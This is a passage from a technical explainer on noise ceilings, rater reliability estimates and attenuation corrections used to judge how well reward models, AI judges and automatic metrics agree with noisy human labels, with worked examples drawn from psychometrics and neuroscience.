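# Noise ceilings and attenuation corrections for reward models, AI judges and automatic metrics

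## Why does a perfect evaluator score below 100% against human labels?

Developers of language models use automatic evaluators to score or rank outputs in place of people. They check an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same outputs. Those labels contain mistakes and disagreements, so even an evaluator that is always right will disagree with some of them. A noise ceiling estimates the best score an evaluator could get against these labels. An attenuation correction estimates what the evaluator would have scored if the labels had been free of this noise.

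Suppose a test set contains pairs of responses, and one response in each pair really is better. On every pair, each human rater picks the better response with probability 0.8, independently of the other raters, and the test set holds one rater's label per pair. A perfect evaluator always picks the better response, so it matches the label exactly when the rater was right, and it scores 80% on average. To do better, it would have to predict which labels are wrong, and the pairs contain no information about that.

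Suppose a second rater, also 80% accurate, independently labels the same pairs. Both raters are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and since a pair has only one wrong answer, they agree there too. The two raters therefore agree on 68% of pairs, less than the 80% that the perfect evaluator reaches against one rater, because both raters make mistakes and the evaluator makes none. The same asymmetry appears when neuroscientists compare a model of a neuron with recordings. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (2025) points out that noise affects both sides when comparing two recordings of a neuron's response to the same sound, but only one side when comparing a noise-free model with a single recording.

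Collecting more pairs doesn't change the perfect evaluator's expected score of 80%. It only reduces the spread around it, from typically within about 4 points on 100 pairs to within about 0.4 points on 10,000. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* covers the same problem for correlations, where errors of observation pull the observed correlation below the true one and more observations don't correct it. Using more raters per pair does raise the score, because a majority of three such raters is right on 89.6% of pairs, and the perfect evaluator's expected score rises to 89.6%.

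### Three kinds of evaluator and how developers test them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers fit it to human comparisons of responses, then use its scores as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards responses that people prefer. The usual test is accuracy on preference pairs, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people chose.

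An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide which of two answers is better, whether an answer passes, or what grade it deserves. Judges increasingly serve as reward models in training. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests judges for that role on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about whether a cited source is relevant and whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

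Automatic metrics are the oldest of these tools. A metric computes a score with a fixed formula or a small trained model, for instance by measuring the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. Researchers usually validate a metric by its correlation with human ratings, across individual outputs (item level) or across the average scores of whole systems (system level).

Scores on such tests vary a lot. On a set of human preferences over responses to English prompts, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports 62% accuracy for the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and 70% for an ensemble of AI judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports accuracies between 69% and 87% for six AI judges on the 1,865 items of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. The six judges aren't necessarily better than the ensemble, because they were tested on different items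 with different labels. A score of 70% might be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how often the labels are right.

### The model behind the ceiling

The standard way to reason about this comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests. Write $X_{ij}$ for the rating that rater $j$ gives to item $i$. The theory splits it in two:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + E_{ij}$$

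$T_i$ is the true score, the average rating item $i$ would get from all raters in the population. $E_{ij}$ is the rater noise, which is the rest of the rating. Nobody observes either part on its own.

The argument relies mainly on two properties of the noise. First, noise has zero correlation with the true score, because $T_i$ is an average over raters and deviations from an average cancel out on every item. Second, one rater's noise is independent of another's and of the evaluator's errors. In *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (1997), Traub treats the zero correlation as true by construction, but calls the independence of errors across measurements a "crucial assumption", which data can violate.

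Because the two parts don't correlate, their variances across items add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Suppose people rate summaries, and the true scores and the noise in a single rating each have a variance of 1. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.5. Averaging four ratings reduces the noise variance to 0.25 and raises the reliability to 0.8. Reliability also equals the expected correlation between two equivalent references (two sets of ratings with the same number of raters, drawn from the same population), so researchers can estimate it without knowing the true scores.

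The highest correlation to expect from an evaluator is the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.71 against one rating in this example and 0.89 against the mean of four. The square root reflects the same asymmetry as in the opening case, where two raters agree 68% of the time but a perfect evaluator agrees with a rater 80% of the time. If we code each label in that case as +1 when the rater prefers the first response and −1 when the rater prefers the second, and the first response is better half the time, two raters correlate at 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is the reliability of a single label. The perfect evaluator correlates with a label at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, the square root of 0.36.

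### Errors that raters share

The term "true score" is misleading, because a true score is an average opinion and includes anything the raters have in common. If raters generally like long answers, long answers have higher true scores, and adding a thousand raters with the same taste won't change that. The reliability formula counts this shared error as signal.

Suppose that on 5% of the pairs in the earlier example, the worse response is a confident, well-written falsehood that each rater picks 80% of the time. On the other 95%, each rater still picks the better response 80% of the time. Two raters still agree on 68% of pairs, because 0.64 + 0.04 is the same whichever response they favor. But an evaluator that always picks the better response now scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% against one rater's labels, while one that picks the falsehoods on those 5% and the better response elsewhere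 scores 80%. Against the majority votes of a very large panel, they score 95% and 100%. The evaluator that shares the raters' errors scores higher, and no statistic of agreement between raters would reveal those errors.

Experiments on label noise often leave out systematic errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), for example, models noise in preference data by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, and measures how much accuracy reward models keep when 30% of the labels are swapped. This is a reasonable model of slips and misclicks, but a preference for long answers would swap labels on a particular kind of pair, and a reward model could learn that pattern.

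### What the labels are meant to stand for

Whether a dissenting label counts as an error depends on the target, which is what the reference (the labels or ratings used in the test) is supposed to represent. The same 80% can therefore be interpreted in at least three ways.

The target may be one person's view, as for an assistant that serves a single user. If that user would give the same answers when asked again, her labels contain no noise, and the ceiling is 100%. An evaluator that predicts only what people in general prefer would score only 80%, losing the other 20 points because it fails to capture her own preferences. If she repeats her choice on only 90% of pairs, and is equally likely to slip on any pair, the ceiling drops to about 95%.

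For a product with millions of users, the target is more likely the average view of a population. Sincere disagreement with that average then counts as noise. The ceiling is 80% against one randomly chosen rater and approaches 100% as the panel grows. Brain researchers face the same choice when they model a group of people. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) explains that even the true model of the group would not predict each subject perfectly, because subjects differ and measurements are noisy.

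Some targets are facts that don't depend on people's opinions, such as whether a source supports a claim. For these targets, the ceiling depends on how often the labels are correct, and adding raters raises it only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. In the example with the falsehoods, an evaluator that reports the facts can't score above 95%, no matter how many people vote.

So a dataset's noise ceiling is undefined until someone specifies what the labels represent and how many raters contributed to each one.

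### The raw score, the ceiling and the corrected score

An evaluator that picks the better response on 90% of pairs, with errors unrelated to the raters' errors, gets a raw score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% against one rater from the opening case. The noise ceiling is 80%. The corrected accuracy, which estimates how often the evaluator matches the unobserved right answer, is 90%.

If the roles are swapped, so that the raters are right 90% of the time and the evaluator 80%, the raw score is again 74%, but the ceiling is 90% and the corrected accuracy is 80%. The raw score alone therefore can't distinguish a good evaluator on poor labels from a worse evaluator on good labels. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about correlations in sensory neuroscience, where a raw value of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of noisy data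 or a poor model of clean data.

The ceiling is a property of the test data, which is why Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) call it the "test-data-noise ceiling" in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*. They note that it assumes unlimited training data, so an evaluator can fall short of it because its developers had too few training examples.

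*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), which introduced software for comparing models with brain activity, gives a simple rule for using the raw score to decide what to improve. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, researchers should look for a better model. If it reaches the ceiling and the ceiling is far below 1, they should improve the measurements, because the present data can't reveal any remaining faults. For evaluators, the second case means paying for more raters or more careful ones.

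Reports mix these quantities up in several ways. One is to divide the raw score by the ceiling and call the result the corrected score. This works for correlations if the only noise is in the reference, but it doesn't work for accuracies. If an evaluator that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74% against a ceiling of 80%, dividing gives 92.5%, and a coin flip would get 50/80 = 62.5%. Another is to compare corrected figures directly with raw ones. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that the two are not directly comparable, and that correcting a correlation does not improve the underlying measure. The gap between them can be large. In *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities*, Stier, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) predicted average bias scores from three features of each city.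 Their model explained 24% to 41% of the raw variance between cities for 2015–2020, and an estimated 38% to 93% after correction for noise.

The word "ceiling" is ambiguous. A noise ceiling is the best score that any judge could be expected to get, including judges nobody has built. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that check the work of computer-using agents, uses "accuracy ceiling" for the best score any tested judge has reached so far, which is 89.7%, by Claude Opus 4.8.

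### From mental tests to language models

Charles Spearman published the correction in 1904 in "The Proof and Measurement of Association Between Two Things". He wanted to know how simple mental tasks relate to general ability. According to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014), he concluded that the low correlations in his data came more from poor measurement than from a weak underlying relationship.

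Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the day, had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers on both physical and mental traits, and Spearman had "corrected" the mental one to 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula was clearly wrong because it sometimes gave correlations above 1. Spearman (1910) defended the need for a correction, arguing that an estimated correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well somebody measured two things as on the things themselves. According to Traub, Spearman attributed values above 1 to sampling error and advised setting them to 1.

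William Brown's objection from the same year has held up better. He argued that measurement errors are not really random, and later published data to support this. Spearman conceded that errors could be linked, for example when a person is ill while taking both tests, and answered that the investigator should design a better experiment. The formula itself does not correct for linked errors. When Melvin Novick and Frederic Lord systematised the theory in the 1960s, they kept the assumption that errors are independent.

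Sensory neuroscientists face the same problem. A neuron responds differently each time an animal hears the same sound, so even a perfect model of the neuron can't predict every response. Maneesh Sahani and Jennifer Linden split the variance in recorded responses into the part the stimulus explains and the part it doesn't. Hsu and colleagues divided a model's correlation by the highest correlation any model could achieve. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (2026) still uses the second method to score its models.

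Machine learning researchers began to use noise ceilings when they tested deep networks as models of the brain. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014) used one to judge how well such networks account for activity in a region of visual cortex. Some studies correct their scores for noise, but *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) plots the ceiling next to the raw results.

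Applying the method to reward models and AI judges takes little new theory. Several raters judging one output correspond to several recordings of one sound, and the evaluator corresponds to the model. But neuroscientists mostly work with correlations, while tests of reward models mostly report accuracy on two-way choices, and dividing that accuracy by the ceiling gives the wrong answer.

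## How is the reliability of human ratings estimated?

Reliability equals the expected correlation between two equivalent references, so a developer could measure it by having two panels from the same population rate every output and correlating the two sets of average ratings. Hardly anyone pays for a second panel, so developers usually split one panel in two, correlate the halves' average ratings, and adjust the result for the smaller size of each half.

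### The split-half procedure

Suppose ten people rate each of 200 summaries, and the reference is the mean of the ten ratings. Estimating the split-half reliability takes five steps:

1. Divide the ten raters at random into two groups of five.
2. Average the ratings of each summary within each group, which gives two lists of 200 averages.
3. Correlate the two lists across the summaries.
4. Adjust the correlation upward, because the reference averages ten ratings and each half averages only five.
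5. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.

Step 3 works because, if rater noise is independent, the two halves have only the true scores in common. Their covariance across summaries is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. With $k$ raters in the full panel, each half averages $k/2$ ratings and has a noise variance of $2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)/k$, so the expected correlation between the halves is:

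$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(E)/k}$$

This is the reliability of a five-rater reference. The ten-rater reference has half as much noise variance, $\mathrm{Var}(E)/k$. Solving the equation for that quantity gives $\mathrm{Var}(T)(1-r)/(2r)$, and substituting it into the reliability of the full panel gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)/k} = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)/(2r)} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

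If the ratings from two halves of a panel correlate at 0.68, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the full panel's reliability as (2 × 0.68)/(1 + 0.68) = 0.81. Spearman and Brown published the formula independently in 1910.

Starting from a single rater with reliability $r_1$, the same algebra gives the reliability of the mean of any number of raters:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a single rater has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3/3.7 = 0.81. Reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters, and reaching 0.95 takes 45. The formula assumes that additional raters are as good as the existing ones, so adding less careful raters will improve reliability by less than it predicts.

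Single-rater reliability is often low when the task calls for judgment. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which tests AI judges on interpretations of what people said, reports a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for individual human ratings and acceptable values only when the ratings are averaged.

### Details that change the answer

The result of a single split depends on which raters land in each half, so *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges against workers' ratings averaged by occupation, uses 200 random splits. The median correlation between halves is 0.049, which steps up to a reliability of 0.093. The reported interval for the correlation is 0.010 to 0.087, or about 0.02 to 0.16 after stepping up, so the data show that reliability is low but don't determine it precisely. Workers in the same occupation rated different tasks,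 so the calculation mixes differences between raters with differences between tasks. The low value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workers disagree about the same response, and the audit warns that the calculation can't replace repeated ratings of one response. The split also needs at least two raters per occupation, so it covers only 237 of the 307 occupations.

The estimate depends slightly on whether the formula $2r/(1+r)$ is applied before or after averaging across splits. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, advise applying it to each split's correlation and then averaging. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which estimates a ceiling for ratings of how authentic images look, instead averages the correlations after a Fisher transformation (a standard way of averaging correlations)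 and then applies the formula. If two splits gave correlations of 0.4 and 0.6, the first order would yield 0.661 and the second 0.673. The gap shrinks as the splits' correlations become more alike, so it matters little in a large dataset.

Two halves of a very noisy panel can correlate negatively by chance. The formula then gives a negative reliability, which has no real square root, so the ceiling is undefined. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues set the estimate to zero in such cases. This is sensible for one dataset but biases the average over many, as the simulations described below show.

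### The variance route and the intraclass correlation

Reliability can also be estimated without splitting the ratings, by using the disagreement within each item to measure the noise. Suppose each item has eight ratings, with an average variance of 4 around the item's mean. The noise in a mean of eight ratings then has a variance of 4/8 = 0.5. If the item means have a variance of 2 across the dataset, noise accounts for 0.5 of that and true scores for the other 1.5, so the reliability is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

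This is an intraclass correlation, or ICC. Statisticians usually write it with mean squares from an analysis of variance. For $k$ ratings per item, the between-item mean square $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the item means, and the within-item mean square $MS_W$ is the average variance within items:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W} \qquad \mathrm{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B}$$

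ICC(1,1) is the reliability of a single rating, ICC(1,k) is the reliability of the mean of k ratings, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. Reliability can be estimated from variances or from split halves, and the two methods should agree because they estimate the same ratio. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used both on data in which about 30 people described each of several hundred concepts. The variance and split-half estimates were 0.916 and 0.909 for abstract words, and 0.969 and 0.968 for concrete ones, with 1,000 random splits used for the split-half estimates.

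There are several ICCs, and they treat raters differently. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), by Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss, gives guidelines for choosing among six forms, three for single ratings and three for averages:

| Who rates what | Form | Differences in rater severity |
|---|---|---|
| Each item has its own random set of raters | ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | Count as noise |
| The same raters rate every item, as a sample from a larger population | ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | Count as noise |
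| The same raters rate every item, and only these raters are of interest | ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | Left out |

Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything high or low. Whether it counts as noise depends on how the developer will use the reference. If the same four people rate every summary and one of them is harsh, she lowers every average by the same amount, which does not affect correlations. Suppose the variance is 1 for true scores, 0.5 for severity and 1 for the remaining noise. With four raters, ICC(2,k) is 1/(1 + 0.125 + 0.25) = 0.73, while ICC(3,k), which excludes severity, is 1/1.25 = 0.80. In this case, ICC(3,k) is the figure that limits a correlation. If each summary has different raters, differences in severity raise some averages and lower others, so severity counts as noise.

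The table's wording can therefore lead a developer whose raters are a sample from a larger population to pick ICC(2,k), even when severity can't affect the correlation. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* presents the original six forms alongside a later list of ten by McGraw and Wong, which includes the missing combination of sampled raters with severity left out. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, ask researchers to state which form they used, because the forms rest on different assumptions. The difference in reliability between a single rating and an average can be particularly large. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the average, using the one-way form because not every listener heard every clip.

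In human evaluations of language models, each rater often sees only some of the items, and the raters' sets overlap. *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* criticizes guidelines for not discussing such incomplete designs. The one-way form of the intraclass correlation is a reasonable default for them if items are assigned to raters at random.

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people how strongly a property applies to a concept, such as motion to "bus", either on its own or in a sentence written to strengthen or weaken the link. They collected almost 12,000 ratings, with 8 to 20 per item. To estimate reliability with equal numbers of ratings, they drew eight per item from different people, computed the ICC, and averaged the results over 20 such draws. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.40 for concepts on their own, 0.27 with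 weakening sentences and 0.24 with strengthening ones. Means of eight ratings had reliabilities of 0.84, 0.74 and 0.72. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.90 would take 14 raters per item for concepts on their own and 25 to 29 for concepts in sentences.

They ran three checks on these numbers. Ceilings from split halves came within 0.005 of the ICC-based ones. When they shuffled the ratings across items, which destroys any true scores, the estimated reliability of the mean of eight ratings was below 0.13 in 95% of shuffles. The study also collected data in two rounds with different participants, and the item averages from the two rounds correlated at 0.81, 0.71 and 0.66, slightly more than the estimated reliabilities predict. This last check is the most convincing because the second round is close to a second panel of raters, which few studies pay for.

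### Uneven numbers of ratings and ρ-Perfect

Drawing equal subsamples wastes ratings when some items have five and others have hundreds. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proposes an estimate that uses all of them. It starts from a perfect predictor, which outputs the expected average rating of each item. The variance of the observed averages is the variance of these predictions plus the average noise variance, and the noise in each item's average can be estimated from that item's own ratings. For $n$ items, where item $i$ has $m_i$ ratings with sample variance $s_i^2$, and the item averages have variance $s_y^2$:

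$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2/m_i}{s_y^2}}$$

The quantity under the root is the reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. Items with few ratings or heavy disagreement contribute more noise, and the $m_i$ and $s_i^2$ can differ between items. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items and three ratings for each. Like the other methods here, this method doesn't work on a dataset with one label per item.

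When every item has the same number of ratings, the formula reduces to the one-way ICC(1,k), even if some items are much noisier than others, because both use the average within-item variance. The formula therefore improves on the one-way ICC only when the number of ratings varies across items, and differences in noise between items matter only in that case.

To validate the estimate, Cumlin would have needed datasets that two separate panels had rated, and knew of no public ones. He simulated them by splitting the raters of four existing datasets into two groups, ten times each. BVCC has 4,974 speech clips with exactly eight quality ratings per clip. MovieLens has 1,349 films with 5 to 583 ratings. SOMOS has 20,100 speech clips, most with about 18 ratings, and MERP has 60 songs that listeners rated for emotional intensity. He computed each reliability measure from one group only and compared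 it with the actual correlation between the groups:

| Dataset | Correlation between rater groups | ρ-Perfect² | ICC(2,k) | Overlapping subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.893 |
| MovieLens | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.898 | 0.879 |
| SOMOS | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.326 | 0.716 |
| MERP | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.554 | 0.807 |

ρ-Perfect² is closest on all four. All the figures describe half of each dataset, so they understate the reliability of the whole. By Spearman–Brown, SOMOS with all its ratings would have a reliability of about 0.46.

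ICC(2,k) does badly on MovieLens, which Cumlin attributes to the large and varying number of ratings per film. If two films have 5 and 143 ratings, the mean number of ratings is 74. But the noise in a film's average rating depends on $1/m_i$, so the two films together are as noisy as if each had about 10 ratings, the harmonic mean of 5 and 143. Setting $k = 74$ would therefore greatly overestimate the reliability. Kolling and colleagues use the harmonic mean for this reason when they apply Spearman–Brown to uneven data.

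The overlapping method, used in speech-quality studies including SOMOS, does worse. It correlates the average ratings from a random half of the raters with those from the full panel. Since the full panel includes that half, the same noise appears in both averages. If every item has the same number of ratings and the full panel's reliability is $r$, the expected correlation is $1/\sqrt{2-r}$, which is 0.71 for ratings that are pure noise. The 0.716 for SOMOS is barely higher, so the method makes a noisy dataset look fairly reliable and barely distinguishes it from pure noise.

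The validation tests only whether ρ-Perfect² predicts the agreement between two groups of similar raters, and both quantities treat shared rater errors as signal. Cumlin reports that the covariance of the two groups' noise was zero to within $10^{-18}$, and takes this as support for independence. Real ratings would not produce a value that small by chance, so the calculation probably gives zero by construction, and it is weak evidence that raters err independently.

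### What happens when repeats differ systematically

The derivations so far treat all differences between raters as random noise around a common score. Maier and colleagues examine how the estimators behave when this assumption is false. They use brain recordings in which one person sees or hears the same sequence of stimuli several times, or several people each go through it once. Each run through the sequence, called a trial, corresponds to a rater, and each time point or image in the sequence corresponds to an item. Each recording site, such as a small volume of brain tissue, has its own noise ceiling, much as fluency and accuracy would each have their own if raters scored both.

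They write every recording as a weighted sum of underlying signals plus noise. Repeats differ only by noise if the weights are the same in every trial, but the weights also vary if different people express the signals to different degrees. They use this model to derive closed-form expressions for four common estimators. They check these expressions on simulated recordings, for which they know the true ceiling, and on three real datasets. One has 12 repeats of 100 images for one participant, another has 80 repeats of 200 images, and the third has 16 people watching the same episode of *Sherlock*.

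With equal weights, the split-half and variance estimates both recover the true ceiling if there are enough items, although the split-half method also needs an even number of trials with equal noise. With varying weights, both estimates are too low, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ trials. Both methods treat all differences between people as noise, although some of those differences would recur if the same people repeated the experiment, and a model could learn to predict them.

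Suppose true scores have a variance of 1, and lasting personal taste and careless slips each add 0.5 to the variance of a single rating. The average of four raters then has a reliability of 1/1.25 = 0.80 as a measure of the population's view. An evaluator that had learned these four people's tastes could explain (1 + 0.125)/1.25 = 0.90 of the variance in their average. With 40 raters, the two figures are 0.976 and 0.988.

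Whether 0.80 is an underestimate depends on what the evaluator should predict. If it should predict what the population thinks, 0.80 is correct, and the extra 0.10 would come from fitting four particular people. The warning from Maier and colleagues applies to evaluators trained and tested on the same small group of raters, whose preferences may differ from other people's. Such an evaluator can legitimately score above the estimated ceiling. It is impossible to tell how far above from the ratings alone, because lasting taste and careless slips look the same when each person rates each item once. In the brain data, the true ceiling for averaged responses could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1.

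The opposite bias appears when the signal is weak. The estimators set negative values to zero before taking the square root, so estimates that are too high by chance are no longer balanced by ones that are too low. Suppose a dataset has 50 items and its ratings are pure noise. The correlation between two halves will typically be about 0.1 or −0.1. A correlation of −0.1 gives a ceiling of zero, but 0.1 gives a reliability of 0.18 and a ceiling of 0.43. The average ceiling over many such datasets is therefore well above the true value of zero.

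Adding items reduces this error, but slowly when the signal is weak. The bound that Maier and colleagues prove for weak signals falls with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving it takes 16 times as many. For strong signals, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of items. In the simulations, the upward bias appeared when there were few trials and the true ceiling was low. So a low reliability from a small test set, like the 0.093 for occupations above, needs a confidence interval before anyone uses it to compute a ceiling.

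For the average of several trials, Maier and colleagues recommend the variance estimate rather than split halves, and regard it as a lower bound when the trials come from different people. They also recommend first subtracting each trial's own mean, which is equivalent to removing rater severity. If noise is correlated between trials, every estimator gives too high a value.

### Comparing one rater with the rest

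Researchers also commonly correlate each rater with the panel's average, and sometimes call the result a human ceiling. It can be useful, but it does not estimate the ceiling against the panel's average.

The careful version leaves the tested rater out of the average. If the panel has $n$ raters, the expected correlation is $\sqrt{r_1 r_{n-1}}$, where $r_{n-1}$ is the reliability of the other raters' mean. The careless version keeps her in, so that her own noise appears on both sides, and the expected correlation rises to $\sqrt{r_1/r_n}$. The best expected correlation with a single rater is $\sqrt{r_1}$, and the two versions lie on either side of it. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, the limit is 0.55:

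| Raters in the panel | Tested rater left out | Tested rater included |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The leave-one-out figure is low because the other raters' average is also noisy. Kolling and colleagues' data match this formula well. For concepts without a sentence, one rater correlated at 0.54 with the mean of four others, and the predicted value is $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.73} = 0.54$.

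Some researchers report the included version as an upper limit and the leave-one-out version as a lower one. Maier and colleagues find that this holds only if the trials are true repeats and the tested trial isn't much less noisy than the rest. When trials come from different people, both versions converge on a value below the true single-trial ceiling. In simulations of the *Sherlock* data, the supposed upper limit fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more trials. Maier and colleagues also examine a method that uses a fitted regression to predict one person's response from everyone else's, then extrapolates to an infinite number of people. It can account for differences between people, but the regression needs a lot of data, and the extrapolated value tends to be too low. They suggest this may explain why models of the brain so often exceed their published ceilings.

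Even a correct leave-one-out figure is a poor guide to how well an evaluator could predict the panel's average. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 recordings of people speaking a second language. One rater's scores correlated with the consensus at 0.57 to 0.62 on average, depending on the criterion. The ceiling for an evaluator against the same consensus is about 0.99, because averaging 80 ratings removes nearly all the noise. An automatic scorer that reaches 0.80 therefore does better than a typical rater but is still far below the ceiling. The typical rater's correlation also depends on whether it is measured by the mean (0.621) or the median (0.733). The gap between the two suggests that some raters did much worse than the rest.

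### Why kappa and alpha don't fit these formulas

Many datasets report only a coefficient of agreement, and it's tempting to use that as the reliability. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement $A$ between two raters with the agreement $A_c$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

In the opening case of two raters who agree on 68% of pairs, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.18/0.50 = 0.36. This equals the correlation between the two raters because there are only two labels and both raters use them equally often. Suppose instead that one rater passes 50% of answers and a stricter one passes half of those and no others. They agree on 75% of answers, kappa is 0.50, and the correlation is 0.58. Kappa and the correlation can differ more on a five-point scale, because ordinary kappa counts 4 versus 5 as the same disagreement as 1 versus 5, while variances and correlations give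 larger gaps more weight. Kappa weighted by squared distance comes much closer to an ICC.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and its value depends on how disagreement is measured. With squared differences, it is close to the one-way ICC for single ratings. With unordered categories, it has the same problem as kappa. In both cases, it normally describes the reliability of one rater's labels, so using it for a five-rater average understates the average's reliability. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic, already gives the reliability of the panel's average, so applying the Spearman–Brown formula to it would overstate that reliability. For the 80 speech raters, the single-rater reliability for fluency is 0.37. Spearman–Brown raises this to 0.98 for the panel's average, and Cronbach's alpha is also about 0.98.

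The reliability of a majority vote also has to be calculated separately, because the Spearman–Brown formula applies to averages. If nine raters are each right 80% of the time, as in the opening case, the average of their labels has a reliability of 0.84, while two independent majority votes of nine raters would correlate at 0.92.

Kappa can also be undefined. *Feasibility, Interrater Reliability and Internal Consistency of the German Environmental Audit Tool*, a study of a checklist for care settings, could not compute it for nine items because at least one rater always gave the same answer. A test set in which nearly every output passes has the same problem, and the remedy is to compute the variances from the individual ratings. Publishing only a kappa makes that impossible, so a dataset's creators should release every rating with an identifier for the rater.

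## What is the highest correlation a metric can reach, and how is a measured one corrected?

Suppose a developer tests a translation metric on several hundred outputs, using the mean of ten ratings per output as the reference. Mean ratings from the two halves of the panel correlate at 0.60, so the reference has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The metric correlates with the reference at 0.65. To judge that figure, the developer can use the attenuation formula to calculate how much noise in the ratings has lowered it.

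### The attenuation formula

The reference score is $Y = T + E$, where $T$ is the true score and $E$ is the rater noise left after averaging. The evaluator can be noisy too, so its score is $M = S + D$, where $S$ is the average score it would give an output over many runs and $D$ is the deviation in one run. $D$ is always zero for a fixed formula, which gives an output the same score every time, but an AI judge that samples its answers can give different scores on different runs.

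If $D$ and $E$ are unrelated to each other and to $S$ and $T$, they contribute nothing to the covariance between evaluator and reference, so $\mathrm{Cov}(M, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(S, T)$. They do increase the variances. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so noise leaves the numerator alone and inflates the denominator:

$$r_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S)\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}$$

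The two ratios under the last root are the reliabilities of the evaluator and the reference, which gives the attenuation formula:

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_M \times \text{rel}_Y}$$

The translation metric is a fixed formula, so its reliability is 1. Its corrected correlation is 0.65/√0.75 = 0.75. Squaring this gives 0.56, so the metric explains 56% of the variance in the true scores, which is the only variance in the reference that any metric could explain.

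Dividing a measured correlation by the square root of the reliability is equivalent to removing the noise variance from the correlation's denominator. A study of brain recordings, *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations in primary and nonprimary auditory cortex*, subtracts the noise variance directly and notes that this works even when only one of the two variables was measured repeatedly.

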